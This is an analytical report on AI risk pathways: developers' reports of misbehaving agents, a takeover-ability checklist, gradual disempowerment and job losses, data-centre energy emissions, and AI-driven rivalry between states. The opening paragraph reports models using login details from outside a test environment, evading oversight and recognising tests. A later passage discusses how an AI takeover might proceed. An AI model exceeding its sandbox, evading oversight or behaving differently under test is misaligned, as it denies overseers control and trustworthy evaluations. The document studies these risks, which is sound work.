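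Developers' own reports provide evidence on the conditions about containment and goals. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune, and several companies' models entered real systems during tests that year. Anthropic, however, rated the risk of dangerous high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. In a deliberately weakened test environment, that model used files or login details from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported that some recent models evade oversight or recognise tests. None of these systems came close to dominating anything, but developers can't yet guarantee that a model will have the goals they intended.

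*Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) offers a checklist for tracking such changes. It lists six abilities that might let AI take over: increasing its own intelligence, planning against opponents, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology, and earning money or making human workers unnecessary. The seventh item is dangerous goals. Baum multiplies the probability of a takeover, which depends on the six abilities, by the probability that the system's goals would make the takeover a catastrophe. A system with all six abilities but safe goals would therefore add little risk, as would a badly misaligned system that can't do much.

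Baum judged that 2024 models fell well short of what a takeover would need, and advised governments to do more if warning signs appeared. Models have since become much better at hacking, and they now speed up the research that improves them. Those are two of the six abilities on the list, so the 2024 judgment is not enough to show that current models also fall short.

### Why few accounts describe the physical steps

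Chin notes that people who argue for the sudden scenario seldom explain how a superintelligence would physically cause a catastrophe. They argue instead that, given a few reasonable assumptions, catastrophe is the default outcome once such a system exists. They want either to prevent anyone from building it or to align it first, and the exact method of attack hardly matters for either goal. Chin had to base the flowchart for this risk on a work of fiction.

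Another reason Baum gives for leaving out details is that a precise account of what a takeover requires could help someone bring one about.

Both reasons are sensible, but the missing steps make it hard to see any barriers after the AI is built. In Chin's flowchart, the AI makes biological weapons. It would need materials and a laboratory, and a company that screens DNA orders might refuse an AI's order just as it might refuse a terrorist's. A superintelligence might get around the screening, but an analyst who never writes down the step of obtaining materials won't ask how hard that would be, and will conclude that only the developer can prevent the harm.

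Chin uses the 1973 coup in Chile as a historical comparison. In March of that year, President Salvador Allende's coalition increased its share of the vote to 44%. Six months later the armed forces overthrew the government, and the dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years. The coup shows how quickly an established government can lose control to a capable group that plans in secret. But Chile's armed forces already had soldiers and weapons. An AI would first have to acquire them or persuade people to use theirs, and the usual arguments leave out these steps.

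### How useful systems could push people aside

People could lose control gradually even without an AI rebellion or superintelligence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labour.

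Kulveit and colleagues think the need that economies and states have for people matters more than it seems, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without that need. If AI does the work, companies and governments can prosper while people do badly.

Suppose an insurance company employs 1,000 people to settle claims. A new AI model settles most claims in minutes, and customers like getting their money sooner. A rival lets the model decide without human checks and cuts its prices, so the company does the same and stops replacing staff who leave. Students see that the jobs are disappearing and train for something else. A few years later, the company can no longer go back to human staff. Meanwhile, the government collects less income tax from insurance workers and more tax from AI companies, and it listens to those companies more closely when it writes new rules.

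Nobody in this story has made a mistake, and the model has done what its owners asked. Kulveit and colleagues describe the forces at work:

- **Competition:** companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't.
- **Scale:** a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, but a human expert needs years of training.
- **Gaps in the rules:** employers of people have to deal with minimum wages, safety standards and social contributions, and few similar rules apply to AI.
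- **Expectation:** people and companies stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which makes the replacement more necessary.

The last of these is a loop, like the control room whose managers cut staff because the agent had a good record.

Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems produce and pass on much of what people read and watch, that limit weakens. People may also come to prefer AI friends and advisers, which have endless patience.

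Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, perhaps because of government payments, but they have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Whether relative disempowerment is a harm depends on what people value. Barrett and Baum assumed for their fault tree that losing control to an AI is not a catastrophe in itself. Kulveit and colleagues consider a permanent loss of influence a catastrophe in itself, even if everyone is well fed. An analyst has to settle this question before drawing the causal path, because the first view puts the harm several steps later than the second.

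The argument about the state is easier to test than the rest. Oil money, like taxes on AI, frees a government from depending on its citizens' work. Many oil-rich states are autocracies, as the argument predicts. Norway is a democracy, but it was one long before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they are in place first. However, even an oil state needs people to staff its army and government offices, while a state with very capable AI might not.

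### Slow decline or sudden collapse?

Kasirzadeh also describes a slow path, but with a different ending. In what Kasirzadeh calls an "accumulative" risk, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. A "decisive" risk, by contrast, involves an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or permanently cripples humanity.

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
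|---|---|---|
| Where the trouble starts | One superintelligent system | Many ordinary AI systems |
| How it spreads | Through nearly everything at once | Through particular sectors, which then affect one another |
| How it develops | Fast and in one direction | Slowly, as society becomes less able to recover |
| What governments need | Central control and emergency plans, as for nuclear weapons | Many bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they see |

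Kasirzadeh's illustrative scenario is set in 2040. AI has spread false information widely, made household devices easy to hack, and eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments spy on their citizens, and few people trust them. Then AI-driven cyberattacks cut the power on three continents. A world without these earlier problems might have survived the blackout, but in this one markets crash, riots break out, and governments too weak and distrusted to cooperate drift into war.

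Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that several harms together can be much worse than the sum of each alone. Suppose false news alone would cost a country $1 billion and a blackout alone $2 billion. If the false news also makes people ignore emergency instructions during the blackout, the total could be $10 billion. A risk model that estimates each harm separately and adds them up would miss $7 billion of that. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has limitless ambitions. These assumptions rule out a sudden loss of control, so doubts about that path are not a reason to dismiss this one.

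Chin uses the Flash Crash as a historical example of gradual loss of control. On 6 May 2010, leading American stock indices plunged and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly wiping out almost $1 trillion. Investigators found that one very large sell order had set off a wave of selling by high-frequency trading programs. Although the crash took minutes, traders had spent years handing the market over to such programs. Testing one program alone would not have shown how the programs would react to one another.

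The Flash Crash is a good example of an accumulative risk, in which fragility grows until a trigger causes a collapse. But it is a poor example of disempowerment, because the market recovered the same afternoon, nobody died, and people kept the power to change the rules. Chin follows Kasirzadeh in defining gradual loss of control as a build-up that ends in a critical event, but bases the flowchart on Kulveit and colleagues, whose path needs no such event. The difference matters for prevention because backup power and pauses in trading can limit a collapse, but they do nothing for people who are slowly losing their influence while these systems keep working.

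One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that Covid-19 showed how fast a local crisis becomes a global one. The pandemic did spread fast, but the world recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

The other objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions well enough to predict anything. Kasirzadeh replies that the real world is this complicated, and that a model that reflects this complexity can help people choose the right things to monitor. This is a fair defence of monitoring, but it doesn't explain how anyone would recognise the critical threshold before crossing it. Kasirzadeh leaves the setting of thresholds to later work.

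### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may be unable to stop a gradual loss of control even if they notice it, because each attempt to resist depends on a system that is itself under pressure. For example, voters might demand a law that protects jobs. But companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence both politicians and public opinion, and the resulting rules let them earn still more. By the time most people want to act, they may have less money and fewer ways to put pressure on anyone.

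*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that the scenarios from Kasirzadeh and from Kulveit and colleagues are too smooth, because every feedback loop makes matters worse and hardly anybody fights back. People in real societies interpret what is happening to them. They form movements, which provoke counter-movements, and countries choose different rules. The expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before such AI exists. People have slowed, reversed or diverted many trends in the past.

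Kulveit and colleagues explain why they expect resistance to fail, but Jedlička is right that they give much more detail on the forces that push people aside than on the resistance those forces might meet. A pathway model could include both, with a strike or a new law as a barrier that may hold or fail. A society that resists may keep control, but it may also end up in violent conflict, which the gradual scenarios leave out.

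### The missing office jobs

Of the steps in the gradual path, the displacement of human labour has the most data. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises a November 2026 report by two American research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. Companies have mostly stopped hiring for these jobs rather than laying people off.

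This fits the story of the insurance company, but the evidence that AI is the cause is weak. The 1.5 million is the gap between actual employment of about 31.9 million and the 33.4 million the country would have had if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued, not a count of jobs that disappeared. Growth might have slowed even without AI, and the researchers themselves point to higher interest rates and to companies that hired too many people during the pandemic.

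The timing also counts against AI as the main cause, at least at first. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the losses in the main white-collar industries from late 2022, when ChatGPT had just come out. Few companies could have replaced many office workers with AI so soon.

Comparisons between workers who are more and less exposed to AI are better evidence than a national total, because interest rates affect both groups. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average in industries that use AI widely, while it barely changed in the wider economy. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that among new graduates whose subjects were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went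 into lower-paying industries.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found no such effect on employment. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, used records of how people use Anthropic's models to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. In the occupations that use AI most, real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023, with the largest fall among the lowest earners, but the number of jobs didn't detectably change.

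These results can both be true. If companies stop hiring but keep their existing staff, beginners suffer first and total employment in each occupation changes slowly. Lower wages would also reduce workers' economic influence, even if nobody lost a job. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start office careers, but nobody knows what share of the missing 1.5 million it accounts for.

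AI might also displace workers without coming close to disempowering people. In *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey forecast, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect that the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. About 11 million workers might have to change occupation, and only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. If this is right, the transition will be painful, but companies will still need people. The forecast fails if AI learns the new jobs as quickly as people do.

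None of these studies measures the later steps, in which lost work leads to lost influence over companies and governments. Those steps don't necessarily follow, since a country can have fewer office workers and still be a functioning democracy.

### The incentives behind the last step

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that the two most common labels for AI risks, "misuse" and "accident", encourage investigators' habit of looking for the person or machine that acted last before an accident. "Misuse" draws attention to a bad user and "accident" to a faulty system, but both labels hide the incentives that led people to take the risk.

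One example is a fatal crash of a self-driving Uber in 2018. People first blamed the car's vision system, but the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing their unit. A better camera would not have helped, and different engineers might have made the same choice under the same pressure.

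Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this a structural perspective. They compare it to studying an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than which skier set it off. The test is whether the risk would stay about the same if one person or company behaved differently. In the insurance example it would, because if the company kept its human staff, it would lose customers to its rival, and the rival's AI would settle their claims.

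Existing incentives can make AI more dangerous, as at Uber. AI can also change the incentives, for example by making it cheaper to buy software than to hire people. Harm can follow even if no AI system fails and nobody misuses one.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone helped to write, warns against treating "structural" as a third category alongside misuse and accident, because most disasters involve a mixture of bad intentions, incompetence and bad incentives. One reader objected to describing the Uber crash simply as an accident, arguing that the engineers had chosen to put appearances above safety.

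The sudden path has structural causes too. A developer that wants to spend another year on safety may worry that a rival, perhaps in another country, will build the system first. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on the grounds that it could help competitors, which shows this pressure is real. Still, on the sudden path a careful developer can at least make sure its own system doesn't start the catastrophe.

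### Where could anyone step in?

Chin concludes that the risk in the gradual path is difficult to manage upstream because the hazard is something people want. With biological weapons, a developer can try to block dangerous knowledge and keep most of what makes the model useful. In the gradual path, the dangerous ability is skill at ordinary work, which is what customers pay for. A model that couldn't settle insurance claims, write software or answer letters wouldn't displace workers, but it would also be of little use.

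The later steps belong mostly to other people:

| Step | What could interrupt it | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Models become good at many kinds of work | Slower development | Model developers, if they all agree, or governments |
| Companies replace staff and human checks | Rules on which decisions need a person | Companies that use AI, and regulators |
| Young people stop learning the work | Paid training and jobs for beginners | Employers, universities and governments |
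| Households lose income and bargaining power | Public jobs, cash payments or a share of AI profits | Governments |
| Officials no longer depend on citizens | Fair elections, independent courts and limits on lobbying | Voters, legislators and judges |

The choice of measure matters as well as who takes it. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, argues for keeping everybody in work instead of relying on cash payments. Sperling wants governments to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services, because workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues also supports keeping people in work. A payment replaces lost income but leaves people dependent on whoever pays it, whereas workers whom others need can refuse to work.

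One developer can't do much about any of these steps alone. If it refused to sell to insurers, they would buy from another company. But it can help others see what is happening by publishing data on how people use its models. Edlich and Slok could measure where people use AI only because Anthropic had published such data, and governments will need similar data from every large developer to know which jobs to protect or replace first.

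## What if the hazard is the energy that data centres use?

A developer can try to train a dangerous skill out of a model, but even a harmless model needs electricity. For environmental damage, Chin names energy-intensive data centres as the hazard, growing use of carbon-intensive energy as the event, and environmental harm as the consequence. A data centre is a building full of computers, and the path is the same whether those computers are designing a vaccine or drawing cartoons:

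1. People and companies use AI more, and for more demanding tasks.
2. Technology companies build more data centres.
3. The data centres use more electricity.
4. Power stations burn more coal and gas to supply it.
5. The burning releases carbon dioxide (CO₂), which builds up in the atmosphere.
6. The climate warms further, and heatwaves, floods and failed harvests hurt people.

Step four is the easiest to break. If new wind farms or nuclear plants supply the electricity, the path mostly ends there.

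Chin notes that the harm builds up continuously, without a single event that triggers it. Every hour of burning gas adds a little to the damage, whereas in the power grid example there was one wrong command that an engineer could have stopped. Nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular data centre, and there are no near misses to learn from. A barrier on this path can only reduce the amount of CO₂, so it should be judged by how many tonnes it prevents.

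Most of the people harmed by a data centre's emissions had no part in choosing its power source. Economists call this harm an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction. Suppose a data centre can buy gas power for $70 per megawatt-hour (MWh), or wind power with batteries for $90. The gas power releases 0.4 tonnes of CO₂ per MWh, and each tonne does $100 of damage somewhere in the world. The full cost of gas is therefore $110 per MWh, but the data centre pays only $70, so it buys gas. The other $40 falls on people such as a farmer who has never used AI and loses a harvest to flooding. If the data centre had to pay the $40 too, it would choose wind.

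### How much electricity?

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. A terawatt-hour is a million MWh. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts the world's electricity use that year at 28,600 TWh, so data centres accounted for about 1.7%. Their consumption grew by 17% in 2025, and that of data centres built mainly for AI grew by 50%.

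The IEA expects data centres to use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030. InternetUA's *Викиди вуглецю від дата-центрів для ШІ зростуть на 70% до 2030 року* (2026) ("Carbon emissions from AI data centres will rise by 70% by 2030") reports that AI accounts for three quarters of the growth, or about 390 of the extra 515 TWh. Other digital services account for the rest.

Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes the 1,000 TWh to the agency's Stated Policies Scenario. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, explains that this scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force. The forecast has changed little. It was 945 TWh in April 2025, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), and 950 TWh in an update earlier in 2026. Investment has boomed in the meantime, but slow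 grid connections and shortages of gas turbines, transformers and chips have held construction back.

Companies have announced far more data centre capacity than they have built. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts (GW), though some will probably never open. If all 93 ran at full power all year, they would use 438 TWh, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025.

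Better efficiency has not stopped the growth in data centres' energy use. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen by at least a factor of ten each year. If people replaced every conventional internet search with a simple AI query, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. But making videos, or letting an agent work on a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer. If an agent's task takes 500 times as much energy as a question, and both then become ten times more efficient, someone who has switched from asking questions to using the agent still uses 50 times as much energy per task as before.

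Chin labels the environmental path "linear", which fits the steps from power station to climate better than it fits the first few steps. When a task becomes cheaper, people do more of it and developers find new uses for it, so an efficiency gain can feed back into demand.

### Working out the emissions

To get from electricity to CO₂, multiply the number of MWh by the tonnes released per MWh. A figure of 0.4 tonnes is roughly the world average today, and 0.1 would mean a much cleaner supply:

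| Electricity in a year | CO₂ per MWh | CO₂ in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 485 TWh (2025) | 0.4 tonnes | 194 million tonnes |
| 1,000 TWh (2030) | 0.4 tonnes | 400 million tonnes |
| 1,000 TWh (2030) | 0.1 tonnes | 100 million tonnes |

With the cleaner supply, data centres could use twice as much electricity as in 2025 and release about half as much CO₂.

The IEA expects an outcome in between, in which the electricity supply becomes somewhat cleaner but not nearly fast enough to cancel out the extra demand. It projects that data-centre emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes now, or 0.36 tonnes per MWh. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports the agency's forecast for 2030. A 70% rise would bring emissions to about 300 million tonnes, or 0.30 tonnes per MWh.

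A data centre's carbon emissions depend heavily on its location. Kitson reports that by 2030 gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States, coal will supply nearly half in China, and renewables will supply around 70% in the European Union. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 MWh. If gas power releases 0.4 tonnes of CO₂ per MWh, coal power releases 0.9, and everything else releases none, that data centre would cause about 210,000 tonnes of CO₂ a year in the United States, up to 390,000 in China, and about 105,000 in the European Union if gas supplied all of the remaining 30%.

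### Does "catastrophic" fit?

The world releases a little under 40 billion tonnes of CO₂ from energy each year. Data centres account for 194 million tonnes, or about 0.5% of that, and 400 million tonnes would be about 1%. Chin cites a similar estimate that the 200 leading digital companies together cause 0.8% of energy-related emissions. The IEA expects that even in 2035, data centres will cause only about 2% of emissions from electricity.

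Climate change as a whole may meet Chin's standard for a catastrophe, which is several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, but by the following estimate, data centres alone do not come close. Climate scientists estimate that each trillion tonnes of CO₂ warms the planet by roughly 0.45°C. Data centres that released 400 million tonnes a year for 50 years would add 20 billion tonnes, which would warm the planet by about 0.01°C. By comparison, Evans reports that the world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century.

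Contributing only a small share of the problem doesn't justify inaction, because a hundred sources of 1% each would make up the whole problem. Data centres also compete with other users for clean power. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output will grow by about 1,000 TWh a year through 2030. Data centres will need about 100 TWh more each year, a tenth of that growth, and clean power that goes to them can't replace coal elsewhere.

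This path could lead to much more serious harm if demand kept doubling every five years after 2030 and the electricity supply stayed as dirty as today's average. By around 2047, data centres would then need about 10,000 TWh a year, more than a third of the electricity the world used in 2025. They would release 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, a tenth of the current world total. The IEA sees a chance of faster growth after 2030, but it doesn't project growth on that scale. For now, climate change as a whole can be described as catastrophic, but data centres' contribution to it is modest.

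### Bills, fumes and water

Some harms arrive sooner and closer to the building. Electricity bills are the one that gets the most attention, and a data centre can push them either way. Suppose a regional grid costs $1 billion a year to run and delivers 10 TWh, so each MWh costs $100. A data centre then adds 2 TWh of demand:

- **If the grid has capacity to spare**, the same $1 billion is spread over 12 TWh, and the price falls to about $83.
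- **If the grid needs new lines and power stations** that cost another $400 million a year, the price rises to about $117.
- **If the data centre then uses only half of what its owners asked for**, the price rises to about $127.

The third case is a real danger because companies fill data centres with computers gradually and often request a bigger grid connection than they need at first. The IEA concludes that data centres don't necessarily raise prices, and compares the good case to a busy air route, where full planes allow cheaper tickets. It also warns that prices could rise in some places, because building a data centre takes less time than building the power lines for it. Regulators can protect other customers by making the company pay the $400 million itself.

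Places where the most data centres are being built are less likely to have spare power capacity. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak, according to 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) ("IEA: surge in data centre investment may overwhelm the world's grids").

Air pollution is a particular concern where a data centre has its own gas turbines. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power may supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. An on-site plant has to be 30% to 70% larger than the demand it serves, because it cannot draw backup power from the grid. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs of people nearby, though the data centre's customers may live on another continent. The harm depends heavily on exposure, so the same turbine does much less damage in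 an empty desert than next to a school.

Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, which matters more in a desert than in a rainy region. Cooling systems that reuse their water avoid this, but they often need more electricity. A company can therefore reduce one local harm while increasing another, so a site that causes less air pollution may deplete nearby wells.

### What a developer can decide

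Developers make several of the choices that determine their emissions, including how many models to train, how large to make them, how efficiently they run, and which energy-intensive features to offer. Those that build their own data centres also choose the site and the source of power. The Star reports that Google signed a deal for electricity from small nuclear reactors, Microsoft is to use power from Three Mile Island, and Amazon has also signed a nuclear agreement.

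Technology companies also accounted for around 40% of corporate power purchase agreements (long-term contracts to buy the output of a particular power plant), according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. A contract's benefit depends on what would have happened without it, which the data centre's accounts don't show. A contract adds clean power to the grid if it pays for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built. But if it only buys the output of an existing wind farm, the previous customers have to get their electricity elsewhere, perhaps from gas.

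No developer can choose a country's mix of power stations, speed up the queue for grid connections or set the world's total demand for AI. These limits also affect the choices developers can make. In the United States, companies that would have to wait years for a grid connection are planning their own gas plants, so a grid operator's delay can increase a developer's emissions. Building their own plants may not save time, because orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025 and manufacturers can't keep up. According to the IEA's satellite tracking, only about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building.

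Model developers therefore seem to have some control over this hazard, although Chin's conclusion might suggest otherwise. A company that installs gas turbines beside its own data centre could have chosen another fuel, another site or a smaller project, so it can greatly reduce its share of the hazard on its own. A small developer that rents computers from a cloud company has less control, though it can still train fewer models or rent from a cleaner provider.

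No company controls the total energy that data centres use, since customers can go to a rival whose data centres run on coal. The same is true of hacking skills, which Chin nevertheless treats as a hazard of the model. The environmental case therefore differs less from the cyber case than the two labels imply. The clearest difference is that other people control the grid's fuel mix from the start, and that mix strongly affects the harm.

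Chin's split between upstream and downstream measures has a similar problem. It counts efficient data centres and training as upstream, and clean energy and carbon removal (taking CO₂ back out of the air) as downstream. But a developer that powers its own site is also responsible for the clean energy.

### Could AI save more energy than it uses?

AI can also help other industries use less energy, for example by running factories more efficiently or carrying more power on existing lines. e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels* reports the IEA's view that wide adoption of AI applications could reduce greenhouse gas emissions overall. The IEA later estimated that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) a year by 2035. That is about 3% of the world's final energy use and more than three times what data centres are likely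 to use in 2030.

However, the saving that the IEA estimates depends on companies overcoming the barriers to using these tools. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the energy sector is still struggling to adopt them, while electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by half in a single year. The largest barrier that energy companies reported in an IEA survey was a lack of digital skills, which a better model may not fix.

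Economic growth could also offset the savings. If AI makes the economy grow faster, people will travel, build and buy more, and the IEA estimates that this could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. The 3% saving would outweigh the added demand at the low end of that range but not at the high end. The savings and the added demand may each be larger than the data centres' own consumption, so a pathway model that counts only the data centres' electricity use leaves out much of AI's effect on emissions, both increases and reductions. The IEA adds that energy policy and technology will affect demand much more than AI-driven growth will.

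The argument also does little to justify any particular data centre. Software that detects faults in an electrical transformer may need only a small fraction of the computing that a video generator needs, and a society could use such software without also running video generators.

### The lesson of the ozone layer

Chin draws a historical comparison with the Montreal Protocol, an international agreement to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and air conditioners. In 1974, scientists proposed that CFCs might destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from the sun's ultraviolet light. Researchers believe the damage led to more skin cancer worldwide, including among people who had never owned a refrigerator. Governments signed the Protocol in 1987, and it took effect in 1989.

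The harm from data centres' energy use does resemble the damage that refrigerators did to the ozone layer. People who bought refrigerators didn't mean to harm anyone, and no single buyer could have repaired the ozone layer by going without one. Governments solved the problem by changing the rules for all manufacturers at once, so that a company that stopped using the damaging chemicals didn't lose customers to one that kept using them.

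But CFCs were a main cause of the damage to the ozone layer, whereas data centres cause about half a percent of energy-related CO₂. A treaty that closed every data centre would do little to slow climate change. Coal and gas are a closer counterpart to CFCs, but they are much harder to phase out, because whole economies run on fossil fuels, while refrigerator manufacturers could switch to another chemical. Evans notes that at the COP31 climate talks in November 2026, governments failed to adopt even a goal for how much of the world's energy use should be electric. Many governments also want data centres in their own countries, partly because they are competing over AI.

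Speed is another difference. Countries took 13 years to sign a treaty after the first warning about CFCs, while data centres are on course to double their electricity use in five years.

Data centres should be easier to regulate in one respect, because they need permits before they can be switched on. The 93 largest planned AI sites would together need about as much power as Britain does at its peak, and governments could make new clean power a condition of their permits without waiting for a world treaty. A developer that disliked the condition could build in another country, but it would need land, power and permits there too.

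## What if the hazard is rivalry between states?

Governments compete with one another over AI, and that rivalry can be a hazard too. Chin names a destabilised geopolitical environment as the hazard and war as the harm. The event that leads from one to the other could be almost anything. In Chin's flowchart, countries race to develop AI, which raises tension between them until it ends in a catastrophic war.

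Chin calls this a second-order effect because the harm comes from the race to build AI, not from using it. Suppose two countries each suspect that the other wants better AI for its army. They restrict trade, stop sharing research and send more ships to a disputed sea. Two of the ships collide, and the crisis turns into a war. No AI system plays a part in these events, and they would unfold the same way even if the models turned out to be useless, as long as both governments had expected them to work.

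The trigger for a conflict between states may have nothing to do with AI. The dispute over Taiwan, for example, is decades older than chatbots. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xi Jinping warned that China and the United States could come into conflict if they mishandled it, according to Commersant.

Guarding against particular triggers achieves little. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 20 incidents a year could each start a war, and that each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in calm times. The yearly risk of war is then about 2%. If tension doubles the chance for every incident, the yearly risk rises to 3.9%. Preventing one of the 20 incidents would only lower it to 3.7%, whereas restoring calm would bring it back to about 2%.

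### How could a race lead to war?

Rivalry between states can lead to harm when one state fears that another will gain a lasting advantage. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin argues that very capable AI could speed up weapons development and make the future look all-or-nothing. That would raise the stakes of a conflict between great powers even if their leaders only imagined the advantage.

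Suppose two states are arguing over something worth 100 points. Each has an even chance of winning a war today, and each would lose 20 points by fighting, so war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 points to each. If one state expects its rival's AI to become so strong that the state will soon have to give up 90 of the 100 points, waiting is worth only 10. Attacking now looks better than waiting, although both states would be better off with a deal. The rival could promise to leave the state 40 points, but nobody could make the rival keep that promise once it was stronger.

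Influential people do talk about AI in these terms. Chin quotes David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, as saying that "the United States must win the AI race". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". These statements are evidence that the fear exists, but not that anyone would go to war over it. The main objection is that both countries have nuclear weapons. If each side would lose 500 points in a war instead of 20, attacking is never the better choice. An AI lead may also be short-lived. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Chinese models that anyone can download are closing the gap with American ones.

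Faster military decisions are another danger. Martin warns that automated systems could miscalculate and escalate a conflict that nobody wanted. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An automated system might have passed the warning on, or acted on it, before anyone had time to doubt it.

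In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This barrier is sensible, but it is weak if the human has 30 seconds to decide and has approved the last hundred recommendations, like the engineers in the power grid example. But AI can also slow a crisis down. A system that checked the 1983 warning against other sensors might have given Petrov better reasons for his decision. Which effect is larger depends on how armies use the technology, and they keep most of that secret.

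Martin also lists weakened nuclear deterrence. A country with nuclear weapons can deter a surprise attack if enough of its weapons would survive for it to strike back. Better AI might help an attacker find hidden submarines and mobile launchers. A country that feared losing its weapons might use them early in a crisis, or automate the decision to launch.

The attacker would need to be almost perfect, though. If it had a 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines, its chance of finding all ten would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That leaves a 40% chance that at least one submarine survives, which should deter any sane government. But the calculation assumes that each submarine is found independently, and a breakthrough that exposed one might expose them all. The country that owns the submarines might also overestimate the attacker's abilities and panic over a weakness that doesn't exist.

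Only the fear of a rival's advantage fits Chin's label of "second-order" well. If armies use AI to automate decisions or hunt for submarines, a resulting war would be a more direct effect of AI. A developer has some control over such uses because it can refuse to supply an army, but the army may have other suppliers.

Nobody has good numbers for any of these paths. Martin rates war high in severity and moderate in plausibility, and considers it the biggest of the threats that come from human decisions. But Martin says the scores rest on initial intuition. Martin also draws on a 2019 survey in which researchers estimated the probabilities of several AI disasters, including war. The researchers' median confidence in their own answers was 2 out of 7.

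### Why would both sides cut corners?

A race can also do damage without a war, by making the competitors careless. Suppose two developers, A and B, both want to be first with a very powerful system. Each can be careful or hasty:

- Being first with a system that works is worth 100 points. A disaster is worth 0 to both, and so is seeing the rival succeed.
- If both are careful or both are hasty, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one is hasty, it comes first 90% of the time.
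- A careful winner never causes a disaster. A hasty winner causes one 20% of the time.

If only A is hasty, A can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72 points and B can expect 0.1 × 100 = 10. If both are hasty, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 72 |
| **A is hasty** | A 72, B 10 | A 40, B 40 |

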